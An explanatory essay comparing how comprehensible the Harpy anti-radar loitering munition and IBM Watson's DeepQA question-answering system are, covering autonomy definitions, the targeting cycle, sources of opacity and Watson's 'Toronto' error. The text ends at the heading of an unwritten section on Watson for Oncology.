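# Comprehensibility and explainability of military decision systems, from the Harpy loitering munition to IBM Watson

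## Background: decision aids, autonomous weapons and opaque systems

Armed forces use machines to attack targets and to advise the people who choose them, and users understand some of these machines far better than others. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, flies over enemy territory, waits for a radar to transmit, and dives on it if the signal matches one on a stored list. Watson, a program that IBM built to answer questions in ordinary English, gathers thousands of pieces of text evidence, weighs them and returns a ranking of possible answers. It became famous by beating the two highest-ranked players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a result that CNA (2017), a US defence research centre, counted among the recent breakthroughs in artificial intelligence (AI). Watson was not a military program, but software that ranks targets or plans for a military staff works in a broadly similar way.

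A system's operator is the person who launches it, supervises it or acts on its output, as distinct from its developer, its tester or the commander. The Harpy's operator may not know which radar the munition will hit, or whether any radar will transmit, but she can state the rule that it will attack a listed radar that transmits within reach. She can also name conditions in which the rule gives a bad result, such as when the enemy has parked a listed radar beside a school, since the munition does not sense schools. Watson's operator can predict that the system will produce a ranked list, but not which answer will come first. If the top answer is wrong, she probably cannot say which evidence put it there.

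The Harpy is comprehensible in the sense that its trained operator can say in advance what makes it produce an output and when it will go wrong. Watson is opaque because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow, in practice or in principle, how it gets from one to the other.

### Advice and attack

Separately, the two machines differ in how much they do without a human. A decision-support system is software that provides information, rankings or recommendations and leaves the decision to a human. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition closely follows the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets US policy on such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses much the same definition, and Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military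 domain*, sees growing acceptance of it. But the United States has no government-wide definition, as Watts told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means.

Much of the difficulty in classifying weapons comes from the word "selects". The Department of Defense recognises semi-autonomous weapons as a category between advisory systems and full autonomy. These weapons engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The usual example is a homing missile that pursues an aircraft its operator chose before launch. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. The Harpy counts as autonomous under this definition because its operator chooses a class of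 radars and an area, and the munition selects the individual radar to strike. Lawfare gives loitering munitions in general as its example of full autonomy, which is too broad, because many newer ones send images to a control station and wait for a person to authorise the strike.

Watson, by contrast, is a decision aid. It only produces a ranking, and a person decides whether to act on it. A stand-alone program of this kind is not a weapon system, so the US directive does not apply to it, even if a commander relies heavily on its output.

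An autonomous weapon does not, by definition, need sophisticated software. Wood points out that anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar emissions) and close-in weapon systems (automatic guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles) have met the definition for decades, mostly without AI. The close-in systems work mainly from the speed and heading of whatever is approaching. A commentary in Mind Matters (2023) does call the Harpy AI, but uses it as an example of a machine with a single job. It argues that machines with narrow jobs are easier to vet because the number of possible contingencies can grow exponentially with a system's complexity.

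The Harpy is more autonomous than Watson and also easier to understand. This pattern does not hold in general, because all four combinations of high or low autonomy with high or low comprehensibility exist or are easy to construct.

| | Advisory: a human decides | Autonomous: the system selects and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensible** | A car's warning of an object ahead | The Harpy; a close-in weapon that works from speed and heading |
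| **Opaque** | Watson; a machine-trained image identifier that flags possible threats to a guard | The same identifier inside a weapon that fires on whatever it flags |

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control in cars. Its forerunner, which Mitsubishi introduced in 1992, only warned the driver of objects ahead. Manufacturers later let such systems brake and change speed by themselves, but the basic rule they followed was not much harder to state.

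The image identifier comes from Wood and Rebera's *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026). They imagine a security service whose software flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons hidden in its training. A human checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. They then imagine the same software in a weapon that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat, possibly beyond radio range. The software is equally opaque in both cases, but with the weapon, no human can catch the mistake before the man is attacked.

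How much opacity matters depends on what the system can hit, so the bottom right-hand cell is not always the dangerous one. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several areas of close air combat. Wood thinks these programs are almost certainly opaque in some of their decisions, but is not much troubled, because there is little chance of mistaking a civilian for a target in a fight between two jets.

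### The targeting cycle

The choice between a system that advises and one that attacks arises more than once in a military operation. iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), a report by an international expert panel on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), uses the US dynamic targeting cycle as its model, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

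Finding means searching a designated area for objects that meet some initial criteria, and fixing means locating, identifying and ranking the results. Object-recognition software can do much of both, but only for the kinds of object, angle and lighting that its training images covered. Tracking means keeping the sensors on the object as it moves, which requires much the same software plus mapping.

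Most of the legal work happens in the "target" step. Staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon, check the no-strike list and the law of war, weigh the likely collateral damage and obtain approval. Software can propose a weapon or a plan, and the information it shows staff can also influence their judgement. The "engage" step is the strike itself, which an autonomous weapon carries out on its own. The "assess" step involves reviewing the result and deciding whether to strike again. Software can help here too, but the panel doubted that existing methods could deal properly with a wounded or surrendering combatant, who is no longer a lawful target.

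The ICRC focuses on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. iPRAW accepts this focus but divides "selecting" into its component steps, arguing that critical decisions occur throughout the targeting cycle. Its best argument is that early errors carry through to later steps. If software misidentifies a lorry at the fix step, the tracker follows the lorry and the planner proposes a weapon suited to whatever the software mistook it for. A person who approves the strike at the end may be checking only the last step, when the error occurred at the second.

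Once launched, a Harpy carries out every step from finding to engaging without human help. Someone therefore has to answer the questions of the target step before launch, for an area and a period of time rather than for one particular radar. A program like Watson could supply information for all six steps without carrying out any strikes.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers usually describe the human's place in such a process in terms of a "loop", a cycle of decision and action. DiNapoli traces the usage to a 1965 review for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Current usage distinguishes three positions. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot use force until a person commands it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Many missile defence systems work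 this way, and the Department of Defense classes them as "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. With a human off the loop, or out of it, the machine selects and attacks targets with no human input.

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop describing humans as in, on or out of the loop. His main objection, which is hard to answer, is that the human's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it covers all of driving, since she steers and decides when to switch the system on, but she is on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. Similarly, the human is out of the loop once the Harpy is airborne, but in it if the loop includes the decision to launch.

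Another weakness of the loop vocabulary, which bears more directly on comprehensibility, is that it describes a person's position but not what she understands. Wood and Rebera observe that someone in or on the loop may understand the system poorly or be too slow to intervene. Watson's user, for example, is firmly in the loop but cannot follow how the system reached its answer.

Policy still uses this vocabulary, but it is changing. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes current practice as human in the loop and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. According to Formosa Deportiva's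 *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, a presidential memorandum of early June also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 definitions may therefore change.

### Where opacity comes from

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) takes a strict definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning everything about it that bears on whether she should believe the result. Read literally, this makes almost every machine opaque to almost everyone. The Harpy's operator, for example, surely does not know every detail of its receiver. But the definition correctly treats opacity as relative to a person and a time, so a system that is opaque to its operator may be clear to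 an engineer.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguished three reasons why a system may be opaque to a particular person. She was writing about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, but the distinctions also apply to military systems.

- Secrecy: a company or a state withholds how the system works. A weapon with a very simple rule is opaque in this way to anyone who may not see its target list.
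- Technical illiteracy: the workings are open to inspection, but the person inspecting them lacks the training. An infantry officer with the full source code of a ballistics program may be no wiser for it.
- Scale and learning: nobody wrote the rule. A training procedure adjusted a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs fitted the data, and the weights do not line up with reasons that a person would give.

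A security clearance overcomes secrecy, and a course of study overcomes a lack of technical knowledge. Neither does much to make a large trained model understandable, because its own developers face the same difficulty as the user.

Wood and Rebera divide opacity differently, into opacity in practice and opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a human could understand it with enough skill and time, but the user lacks the skill, there are too many connections to go through, or the next version arrives before anyone has finished reviewing the current one. It is opaque in principle when no human, including its developer, can understand it, for example because its layers have no meaning that people can identify, or because it rewrote its own program while running. They argue that models trained on large datasets have a great deal of opacity in practice, and often opacity in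 principle as well.

The boundary of opacity in principle is less firm than the name suggests. Wood and Rebera count mathematics that nobody knows yet among its causes, and a later discovery could remove that cause. Müller uses a stricter category, "deep opacity", only for cases where even an expert's best efforts could not possibly remove the opacity. The difference matters to a research programme because it determines whether better tools are worth building, but it doesn't change the situation of an operator who has forty seconds to approve a strike.

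### Explanations, predictions and records

An explanation is information produced to show why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. For example, a heat map that marks in red the areas of a photograph that counted most towards the label "tank" explains a single output. An interpretable model does not need an explanation because it is simple enough for a person to read directly. Such a model might consist of a single rule, such as "raise the alarm if an object approaches this ship faster than a set speed". Many systems also attach a confidence score, a number that expresses how likely the output is to be right, but the score may not match the real success rate. About ninety of a hundred identifications scored at 90 per cent should be correct, so the score is too high if only sixty are.

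Predictability is how well a person can say beforehand what a system will do in given conditions. Wood discusses an example from Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote on the subject for the UN's disarmament research institute, in which a drone is sent to map a network of tunnels. Nobody can list the drone's movements in advance because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent to map them, and of a fully deterministic program, so the proper test is whether people can say what the drone will do if it meets a given obstacle. People can also predict what a system will do without being able to explain it. A dog handler, for example, may know very well how her dog will react to a stranger without knowing what goes on in its head. Wood uses the comparison with animals to argue that soldiers need this sort of familiarity more than they need explanations.

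A system is traceable when people can use records to reconstruct its output and the human decisions around it afterwards. A log of the image, the software version, the score and the officer who approved the strike would make this possible. The Department of Defense uses "traceable" more broadly, to cover its personnel's understanding of a technology as well as the technology's documentation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In Wood and Rebera's story, the guard looked at the video and saw that the flagged man carried no weapon. A guard with automation bias would have accepted the flag without looking. DiNapoli would replace the "human in the loop" standard with meaningful human control, which requires that humans have enough knowledge, time and power over a system to direct its use of force and be accountable for it.

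## How the Harpy selects a target

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) first tested the Harpy in 1989, and it entered service in the early 1990s. It is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it attacks. It is designed to clear a path for other aircraft by destroying the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", meaning that nobody steers it or picks its target after launch. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, a trade press article, gives a fuller account of how the original model works.

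### A mission, step by step

Staff in a ground control centre plan the mission and program each munition before launch. They enter waypoints that set the route and the area to patrol. They also choose a place where the munition will destroy itself if it finds no radar.

The Harpy carries a library of hostile emitters, a stored list of the signals of the radars it is meant to attack. IAI does not publish who compiles this list for its customers. Presumably intelligence staff compile it from recordings of enemy radars, in which case the operator depends on a list that somebody else wrote.

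Just before launch, the crew tests the seeker (the radio receiver that finds radars) with a radar simulator. A rocket then boosts the munition out of its sealed canister. A battery has three trucks with 18 canisters each, so it can launch 54 munitions in a coordinated attack. Ships can also launch them.

The munition flies to its area and patrols for several hours while its passive seeker picks up radar signals without transmitting any itself. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it can be detected whenever it is in use. A receiver can measure roughly what direction the pulses come from, as well as their frequency, how often they come and how long each one lasts. Radar models tend to differ in the last three, so a stored list can help tell them apart.

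When the seeker picks up a suspicious signal, the on-board software compares it with the library and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the munition homes on it in a near-vertical dive. According to Defense Update, the warhead goes off just above the radar, to do the most damage to the antenna and the facilities around it. If the radar goes silent before impact, the munition can break off and return to its patrol. If no radar has appeared by the end of the mission, it destroys itself over the place the planners chose.

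### What is public and what is not

IAI's current brochure gives no range, endurance, warhead weight or frequency band. More figures are available for the Harpy NG ("New Generation"), which IAI unveiled at the Singapore Airshow in 2016, but they conflict. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* reported that it could stay airborne for about nine hours, at an average speed of 120 km/h and an altitude of 15,000 feet. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016), written at the same show, gave about six hours of loitering. Both could be right if the longer figure includes the flight to the search area. Palladyne AI, a US company, also advertises missions of up to nine hours on its product page, *HARPY*.

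Both reports from 2016 give the NG a 15 kg warhead and describe it as unchanged from earlier models, though reference works often list 32 kg for the original. Estimating the danger to a neighbouring building would require knowing which figure is correct. The range usually published for the original is about 200 km, while IAI says only that the weapon "covers long ranges". Nine hours at the speed Ynetnews gives comes to about 1,080 km of flying, but that includes time spent circling.

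IAI announced in 2016 that the Harpy NG's seeker covered "much lower frequencies" than its predecessor's, to deal with newer air defence radars. Press reports at the time gave the new band as 0.8 to 18 gigahertz, compared with 2 to 18 for the original.

IAI does not disclose how close a match has to be, how the software chooses between two radars that both match, or how often it mistakes one type of radar for another. It is also unclear whether the munition works out the radar's location or only stays within its own waypoints. Defense Update describes only the waypoints, and writes that the Harpy will attack any hostile radar "activated in its vicinity". If that is accurate, a radar a few kilometres outside the planned area could still be at risk.

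### The rule written out

The selection rule is still simple enough to write down. In the version below, the choice of parameters and all the numbers are illustrative, because the real ones are secret. The munition attacks a transmitter if three conditions hold:

1. **Signal:** for at least one radar type on the stored list, |f − f₀| ≤ Δf, |r − r₀| ≤ Δr and |w − w₀| ≤ Δw.
2. **Place:** the transmitter is inside the search area.
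3. **Time:** the time limit of the mission has not passed.

Here f is the frequency the seeker measures, r is the number of pulses per second, and w is the length of each pulse. The corresponding values on the list are f₀, r₀ and w₀, and each Δ is a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match.

Suppose the list contains a radar with a frequency of 3,000 megahertz, 1,000 pulses per second and a pulse length of 2 microseconds, and the tolerances are 20 megahertz, 25 pulses per second and 0.2 microseconds. A signal at 3,010 megahertz, with 990 pulses per second and a pulse length of 2.1 microseconds, would match, but it would fall outside the tolerances if it had only 400 pulses per second. Wider tolerances would match more enemy radars that vary their signals, but also more radars that are not on the list.

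The table applies the rule to five cases, all inside the search area and the time limit.

| Case | Does the signal match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy radar of a listed type, switched on | Yes | The munition attacks |
| Enemy radar of a listed type that switches off | Yes, until it goes silent | The munition can break off its dive and resume its patrol |
| Civil radar, such as an airport's | No, if its pulses differ enough from every listed type | The munition ignores it, unless its values happen to fall within the tolerances |
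| Friendly radar of a listed type | Yes | The munition attacks |
| Listed radar beside a hospital | Yes | The munition attacks, because nothing in the rule refers to hospitals |

Opposing armies sometimes buy the same radars, so a Harpy could attack one on its own side. To deal with this, planners can draw the search area to exclude their own radars or take that type off the target list, though the latter would also spare enemy radars of that type.

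The civil radar is a harder case because published accounts of the rule differ. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, wrote in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that the Harpy checks a database to find out whether a radar is friendly, and attacks if it is not. This implies a list of friendly radars, whereas Defense Update describes a list of enemy ones, so a civil radar on neither list would be attacked under Sharkey's version but not under Defense Update's.

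Defense Update's version is more likely to be right, since a munition that attacked everything not known to be friendly would be wasted on weather stations and fishing boats. But an operator needs more than a likely answer, because both versions are easy to understand and one who learned the wrong version would confidently make wrong predictions.

### What the operator knows at launch

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) observes that someone who launches a loitering munition, unlike someone who fires a homing missile, knows only that it will attack a certain class of target somewhere in a broad area.

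The operator of a Harpy knows the types of radar on its target list, the search area and the time limit. They cannot tell which radar the munition will hit, exactly where that radar will be, when in a period of several hours the strike will come, or who will be nearby at the time.

Planning can reduce some of this uncertainty. A smaller area contains fewer possible targets, and staff can check it beforehand for hospitals, schools and their own side's radars. A shorter patrol leaves less time for anything to change. Other unknowns depend on the enemy, whose radar crews decide when to transmit and where to park. They could also set up a decoy that imitates the pulses of a listed radar. This would presumably deceive the seeker, since the Harpy's own crew tests it before launch with an imitation radar.

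The campaign group Stop Killer Robots warns in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) that it can be uncertain when and where loitering munitions will strike, in areas with a large number and variety of civilians and objects. It suggests this is one reason many current models reportedly need a person to approve each strike.

### The Harpy NG, the Harop and conventional missiles

The Harpy NG follows the same basic rule, but its operator can program several attack scenarios in advance. If the primary target is absent, the munition goes to a secondary one or crashes in a preset area. A trained person could still draw these branches on a sheet of paper. The wider frequency band includes frequencies that some long-range air traffic radars use, so the stored list and its tolerances must exclude more civil signals.

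IAI's Harop is a larger relative of the Harpy that finds targets with a camera. Flight International's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* reports that it carries a 23 kg warhead and that its operator selects targets over a satellite link throughout a six-hour flight. IAI's current brochure, *HAROP* (2025), gives a flight time of nine hours and states that the people supervising the weapon can abort an attack.

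In the hospital case, the Harop's operator may recognise the building if it is in the picture. Nobody could list in advance everything she will consider, so the Harop's choice of target is in one sense less predictable than the Harpy's. But a person has looked at the place before the warhead reaches it, which matters more to the people in the hospital than predictability does.

The Harop depends on a radio link, which the enemy may jam. Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, expects militaries to prefer weapons that stay connected to a person, because these are less likely to hit the wrong target or waste an expensive munition. When militaries cannot count on the link, they have to decide whether to let the machine choose the target. IAI leaves this decision to customers of the Mini Harpy, a 50 kg munition with both a radar seeker and a camera, by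 offering a fully autonomous mode as an option alongside one with a person in the loop.

A conventional anti-radiation missile also homes on radar signals, but it spends much less time searching. The standard American one is the HARM, and the US Navy training text *HARM Missile* describes three ways of using it. In self-protect mode, the missile attacks a radar that immediately threatens the launching aircraft. In target-of-opportunity mode, it attacks a particular radar that matters to the tactical situation. In prebriefed mode, it flies to the area of "known or expected targets" and attacks when it locks on to one.

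Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* uses the HARM and the Harpy to illustrate a distinction from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. Scharre treats homing missiles as semi-autonomous because a person directs them and they have only a short time to find a target. Wood counts anti-radiation missiles as autonomous weapons. Both positions are defensible, partly because a missile fired in the prebriefed mode, towards a radar that its crew only expects to be there, does much the same as a Harpy, but for minutes instead of hours.

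That extra time gives the Harpy its military value. A radar crew that expects a HARM can switch off and wait for it to pass. The Harpy circles for hours, so the crew has to stay off the air for that long, and the radar is of little use to the air defence while it cannot transmit.

### Sales and combat use

Defense Update lists Israel, Turkey, South Korea, China, India and Chile as users of the Harpy. China bought the munitions in the 1990s and later sent them back to Israel for work. In 2005 the Pentagon accused Israel of breaching its agreements with the United States by helping China to modernise the weapon.

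Combat use is much better documented for the Harop than for the Harpy. Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016 and 2020, and Israel has reportedly used it in Syria, including in December 2024. IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" for the Harpy, but it uses the same phrase in its Harop brochure and names no battle in either case.

In May 2025, during its conflict with Pakistan, India reportedly used several kinds of Israeli-designed drone, including the Harop, against military sites in cities such as Karachi and Lahore. Pakistan claimed to have destroyed most of them. India owns both the Harpy and the Harop, so a report that mentions only an Israeli loitering munition or a destroyed radar does not show which one attacked. Wreckage may not identify the weapon either, because the original Harpy has a distinctive delta wing but the Harpy NG uses the Harop's airframe.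 Without the seeker or reliable records, an outsider may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

### An autonomous weapon already in service?

In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre wrote that fully autonomous weapons generally did not exist, with two rare exceptions: the Harpy and the PMK-2, a naval mine that releases a torpedo. He again listed the Harpy as fully autonomous in briefing slides (Scharre, 2018). Like the Department of Defense, he classifies weapons only by whether a person or the machine selects the specific target, because nobody can say how complex a machine must be before it counts as "deciding". He accepts that complexity still matters, because people find a complex machine harder to understand and may not see where it could fail.

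By that test, the classification is hard to dispute as a description of what IAI sells, but how armies use the weapon is less certain. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that it remains unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions*, Watts and Bode's catalogue of such weapons, also cautions that the rules of engagement are uncertain, so a technical capability does not show how a military operates the system.

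Scharre also asked why so few weapons like the Harpy existed, given that the technology was decades old. He found a clue in the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy had in the 1980s and withdrew in the 1990s. The missile could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon, but officers reportedly did not know where to fire it. If they had known where the ships were, an ordinary homing missile would have been enough. The Harpy partly avoids this problem because it can stay in the air for hours until a radar switches on. IAI advertises that customers can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location, a capability that also troubles its critics.

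Sharkey concedes that the Harpy discriminates between targets in a weak sense, but says it cannot tell a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on top of a school. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that radar-hunting munitions in general have the same limitation and cannot recognise civilians or civilian objects close to the radar. Neither claim depends on secret details, because a receiver that measures radio pulses cannot detect what kind of building is underneath.

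Sharkey's objection holds even though no ordinary bomb can recognise a school either, because no person or machine has checked the particular place the Harpy will hit. Scharre and Horowitz observe that a cruise missile may fly for hours while nobody has an up-to-date view of its target, and that the people who launch it estimate the danger to civilians from the target's nature and location. Because they know the location, they can study what stands next to it and call off the launch if it is a school. The Harpy's operator can study only the area as a whole, and a mobile radar may move next to a school after she has finished.

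The Harpy's rule lets a trained operator predict how the munition will respond to a given transmitter, but not which transmitters it will encounter or what will be around them. How well she can predict the effects of an attack therefore depends heavily on where she sends it. Over empty desert where the only radars belong to an enemy air defence unit, knowing the rule is almost enough to predict the effects. Over a city, she could understand the munition equally well and still have little idea who would be near the radar when the warhead exploded.

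## How IBM Watson produces an answer

Watson combines the results of many smaller programs using weights that it learned from examples, so nobody can write out its rule as briefly as the Harpy's selection rule, which has three conditions.

The name "Watson" also causes confusion. In 2011 it meant a single quiz-playing system that ran on 90 servers. IBM then gave the name to a family of commercial products, and IBM's company history page *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* lists weather forecasting and satellite image analysis among their uses. The quiz system and the later products do different jobs with different data, so how well one performs, whether in a quiz, a hospital or an army, is weak evidence about the others.

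### From a clue to a ranked list

A *Jeopardy!* clue describes something, and the contestants have to name it. A wrong answer costs money, so a player needs to judge how likely she is to be right before she presses the buzzer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown et al., 2010) describes how about 20 IBM researchers spent roughly three years on a program that could both answer clues and judge how likely its answers were to be right. IBM's previous question-answering program had answered only 13 per cent of a sample of 500 clues correctly.

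The team called its new design DeepQA. It first built a library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works, then used software to add informative passages from related web pages. Watson could use only this library during a game because it had no access to the web.

Watson's first programs parse the clue and look for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about a chess move from the 1500s (castling). About 12 per cent of the clues in a sample of 20,000 had no such word, so the programs had to infer the type from context. Ferrucci and colleagues say that matching candidate answers to types is a common source of critical errors.

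Several search engines then search the library using queries built from the clue. Other programs extract possible answers from the results, such as the title of an article or a name in a passage, and produce several hundred candidates. The team accepted many wrong candidates at this stage to miss few right ones. The right answer was among the top 250 for about 85 per cent of questions. Later stages cannot add a right answer that is missing from the candidates.

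Quick tests cut the list to roughly 100 candidates. For each one, the system searches the library again, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. This gathers passages that mention the candidate in the context of the clue.

More than 50 scoring programs then assess how well the evidence supports each candidate. In one of the paper's examples, the clue is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and the search finds a passage about Ford pardoning Nixon on that date. One program counts the words that the clue and the passage share, and another looks for long stretches of similar text. Both give Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A third program compares the grammar and scores Nixon higher, because the clue describes the person who received the pardon.

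Other scoring programs check dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. The date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

Finally, the system merges different names for the same answer, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, then uses the scores to rank the answers and give each a confidence score. The researchers ran the system on questions with known answers, and a learning program used the results to set the weight of each score. Some of the learned models combine related scores, such as those that concern passages, and a further model combines their outputs. The system also uses different models for different classes of question, since evidence that helps with a factual clue may not help with a puzzle.

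IBM explains the confidence score more simply in its company history, saying that confidence rises with the number of algorithms that independently arrived at an answer. This misleadingly makes the score sound like a vote. In the pardon example, two of the three programs barely separate the candidates, and the third can determine which one ranks higher if its weight is large enough.

### What the confidence score adds

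Watson's decision to buzz in depended mainly on the confidence score of its top answer. Ferrucci and colleagues show the value of a good score by comparing two imaginary systems that would each get 40 per cent of all questions right. The first system's scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so if it answers only the half of the questions with the highest scores, it gets 80 per cent of them right. The second system's scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so it gets 40 per cent right however few questions it answers. A user of the first system can therefore tell from the scores when to look elsewhere for an answer.

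By 2010 Watson got about 85 per cent right when it answered the 70 per cent of questions with the highest scores. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 per cent of questions and got 92 per cent of those right. The comparison is rough because Jennings had to beat two rivals to the buzzer, while Watson was tested without that competition. An early version of Watson took two hours per question on one processor, and the team cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

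### A worked example

The example below uses only two scores per candidate, and both the formula and the numbers are invented. Suppose the clue is "This river flows through Baghdad". Type match is 1 if the candidate is a river and 0 if it is not. Passage support runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the passages support the candidate. Training has produced this formula:

score = −3 + 2 × type match + 3 × passage support

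The logistic function then converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and higher scores bring it closer to 1.

| Candidate | Type match | Passage support | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigris | 1 | 0.8 | −3 + 2 + 2.4 = 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Iraq | 0 | 0.9 | −3 + 0 + 2.7 = −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Euphrates | 1 | 0.2 | −3 + 2 + 0.6 = −0.4 | 0.40 |

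This table shows a user which evidence counted. Iraq has the strongest passage support but comes second because it is not a river. The table also shows that Iraq is only narrowly ahead of Euphrates, which would rise to 0.45 and overtake it if the weight on type match were 2.2 instead of 2.

The three confidences add up to 1.63, although only one answer can be right, so they cannot all be accurate as probabilities. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would cut the figure for Tigris from 0.80 to 0.49 without any change in the evidence. To interpret a score, a user therefore needs to know how often answers with that score have been right.

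DeepQA could produce a summary much like this table. Ferrucci and colleagues call the summary an evidence profile. It groups the many individual scores under headings such as location, popularity and source reliability. In their example, DeepQA had to name the country that shares Chile's longest land border. Bolivia scored well on popularity because its border dispute with Chile had often been in the news. Argentina, the right answer, came first because it scored better on location, passage support and source reliability.

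The weights depend on the training questions, and neither the table nor the profile shows why they have the values they do. Weights that suit one kind of question may not suit another. In 2008 the team tried DeepQA on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research competition whose questions were much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues. Accuracy was about 35 per cent, compared with more than 50 per cent on *Jeopardy!* at the time. It rose above 60 per cent after the team added some components made for TREC and retrained the ranking on TREC questions. A military staff with its own kinds of question would presumably have needed to retrain the system too.

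The table also doesn't show gaps in the library. If the library lacked the best articles on the Tigris, passage support for that candidate might fall to 0.1. Its confidence would then drop to 0.33, and Iraq would come first with 0.43. The new table would look as orderly as the old one.

Watson could produce hundreds of thousands of scores for one question, far too many for a user to read. Its developers worked out the effect of a component by running experiments, not by reading the weights. They ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years and found that an algorithm's effect changed as they added others that overlapped with it.

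Even so, most of this opacity is practical, not inherent. People wrote the scoring programs and can say what each one measures, so an engineer with full records and enough time could trace much of how Watson ranked one answer first. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a CNA study, cites Watson's victory and similar results as evidence of how inaccessible the "thinking" of AI is to outside probes. That claim is too strong for Watson, given its evidence profiles, but it is closer to the truth for a user who has seconds to act and sees only the summary.

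### The "Toronto" answer

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first televised match, in February 2011. In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle from that war. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks to show low confidence. According to eWeek, its confidence was about 30 per cent, and Chicago was second on its list.

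David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained the error afterwards. Category names on *Jeopardy!* only weakly suggest the type of answer, so Watson gave little weight to this one. If the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city", American cities would have scored higher. TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* adds that there is a Toronto in Illinois and that the Canadian Toronto has an American League baseball team. Either fact could have weakened the evidence against Toronto.

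Giving category names little weight was sensible on the whole, since many are puns (one category about ballet was called "tutu much"). But a human contestant would read "U.S. Cities" as a condition the answer must meet, whereas Watson treated it as one piece of evidence that other evidence could outweigh. The Harpy's rule, at least in the simplified form given earlier, also sets conditions that must be met, so a perfect match in pulse length cannot make up for the wrong frequency.

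Watson's confidence score correctly marked Toronto as a doubtful answer. Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* points out that the score may have been too low for Watson to buzz in on a normal clue, but the final round requires every player to answer. Players in that round bet after they see the category but before they see the clue, so Watson cannot have bet less than $1,000 because it was unsure of its answer, as the magazine claims. The small bet may have reflected the category or Watson's large lead. Viewers could tell that Watson had low confidence in Toronto only from the question marks after it.

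A single wrong answer does not show whether the 30 per cent figure was accurate, because a mistake was the most likely result at that level.

Any staff program that always ranks some option first is in the same position as Watson in the final round. If the screen hides the score, users can't tell a weak guess from a strong recommendation. The other answers on the list are worth showing too, because the right one may be among them. IEEE Spectrum describes an earlier clue in the same game that asked for a period of art, where Watson's list included the right answer but gave it a low probability.

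Viewers noticed the Toronto mistake at once because they knew that the city is in Canada. If Watson had answered Dallas with the same confidence, the question marks would have been the only sign of a mistake for many of them. Strange errors embarrass the developer but are fairly safe for a knowledgeable user. A plausible error in an unfamiliar subject is more dangerous, and users are most likely to want a machine's help with subjects they don't know well.

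### Watson for Oncology

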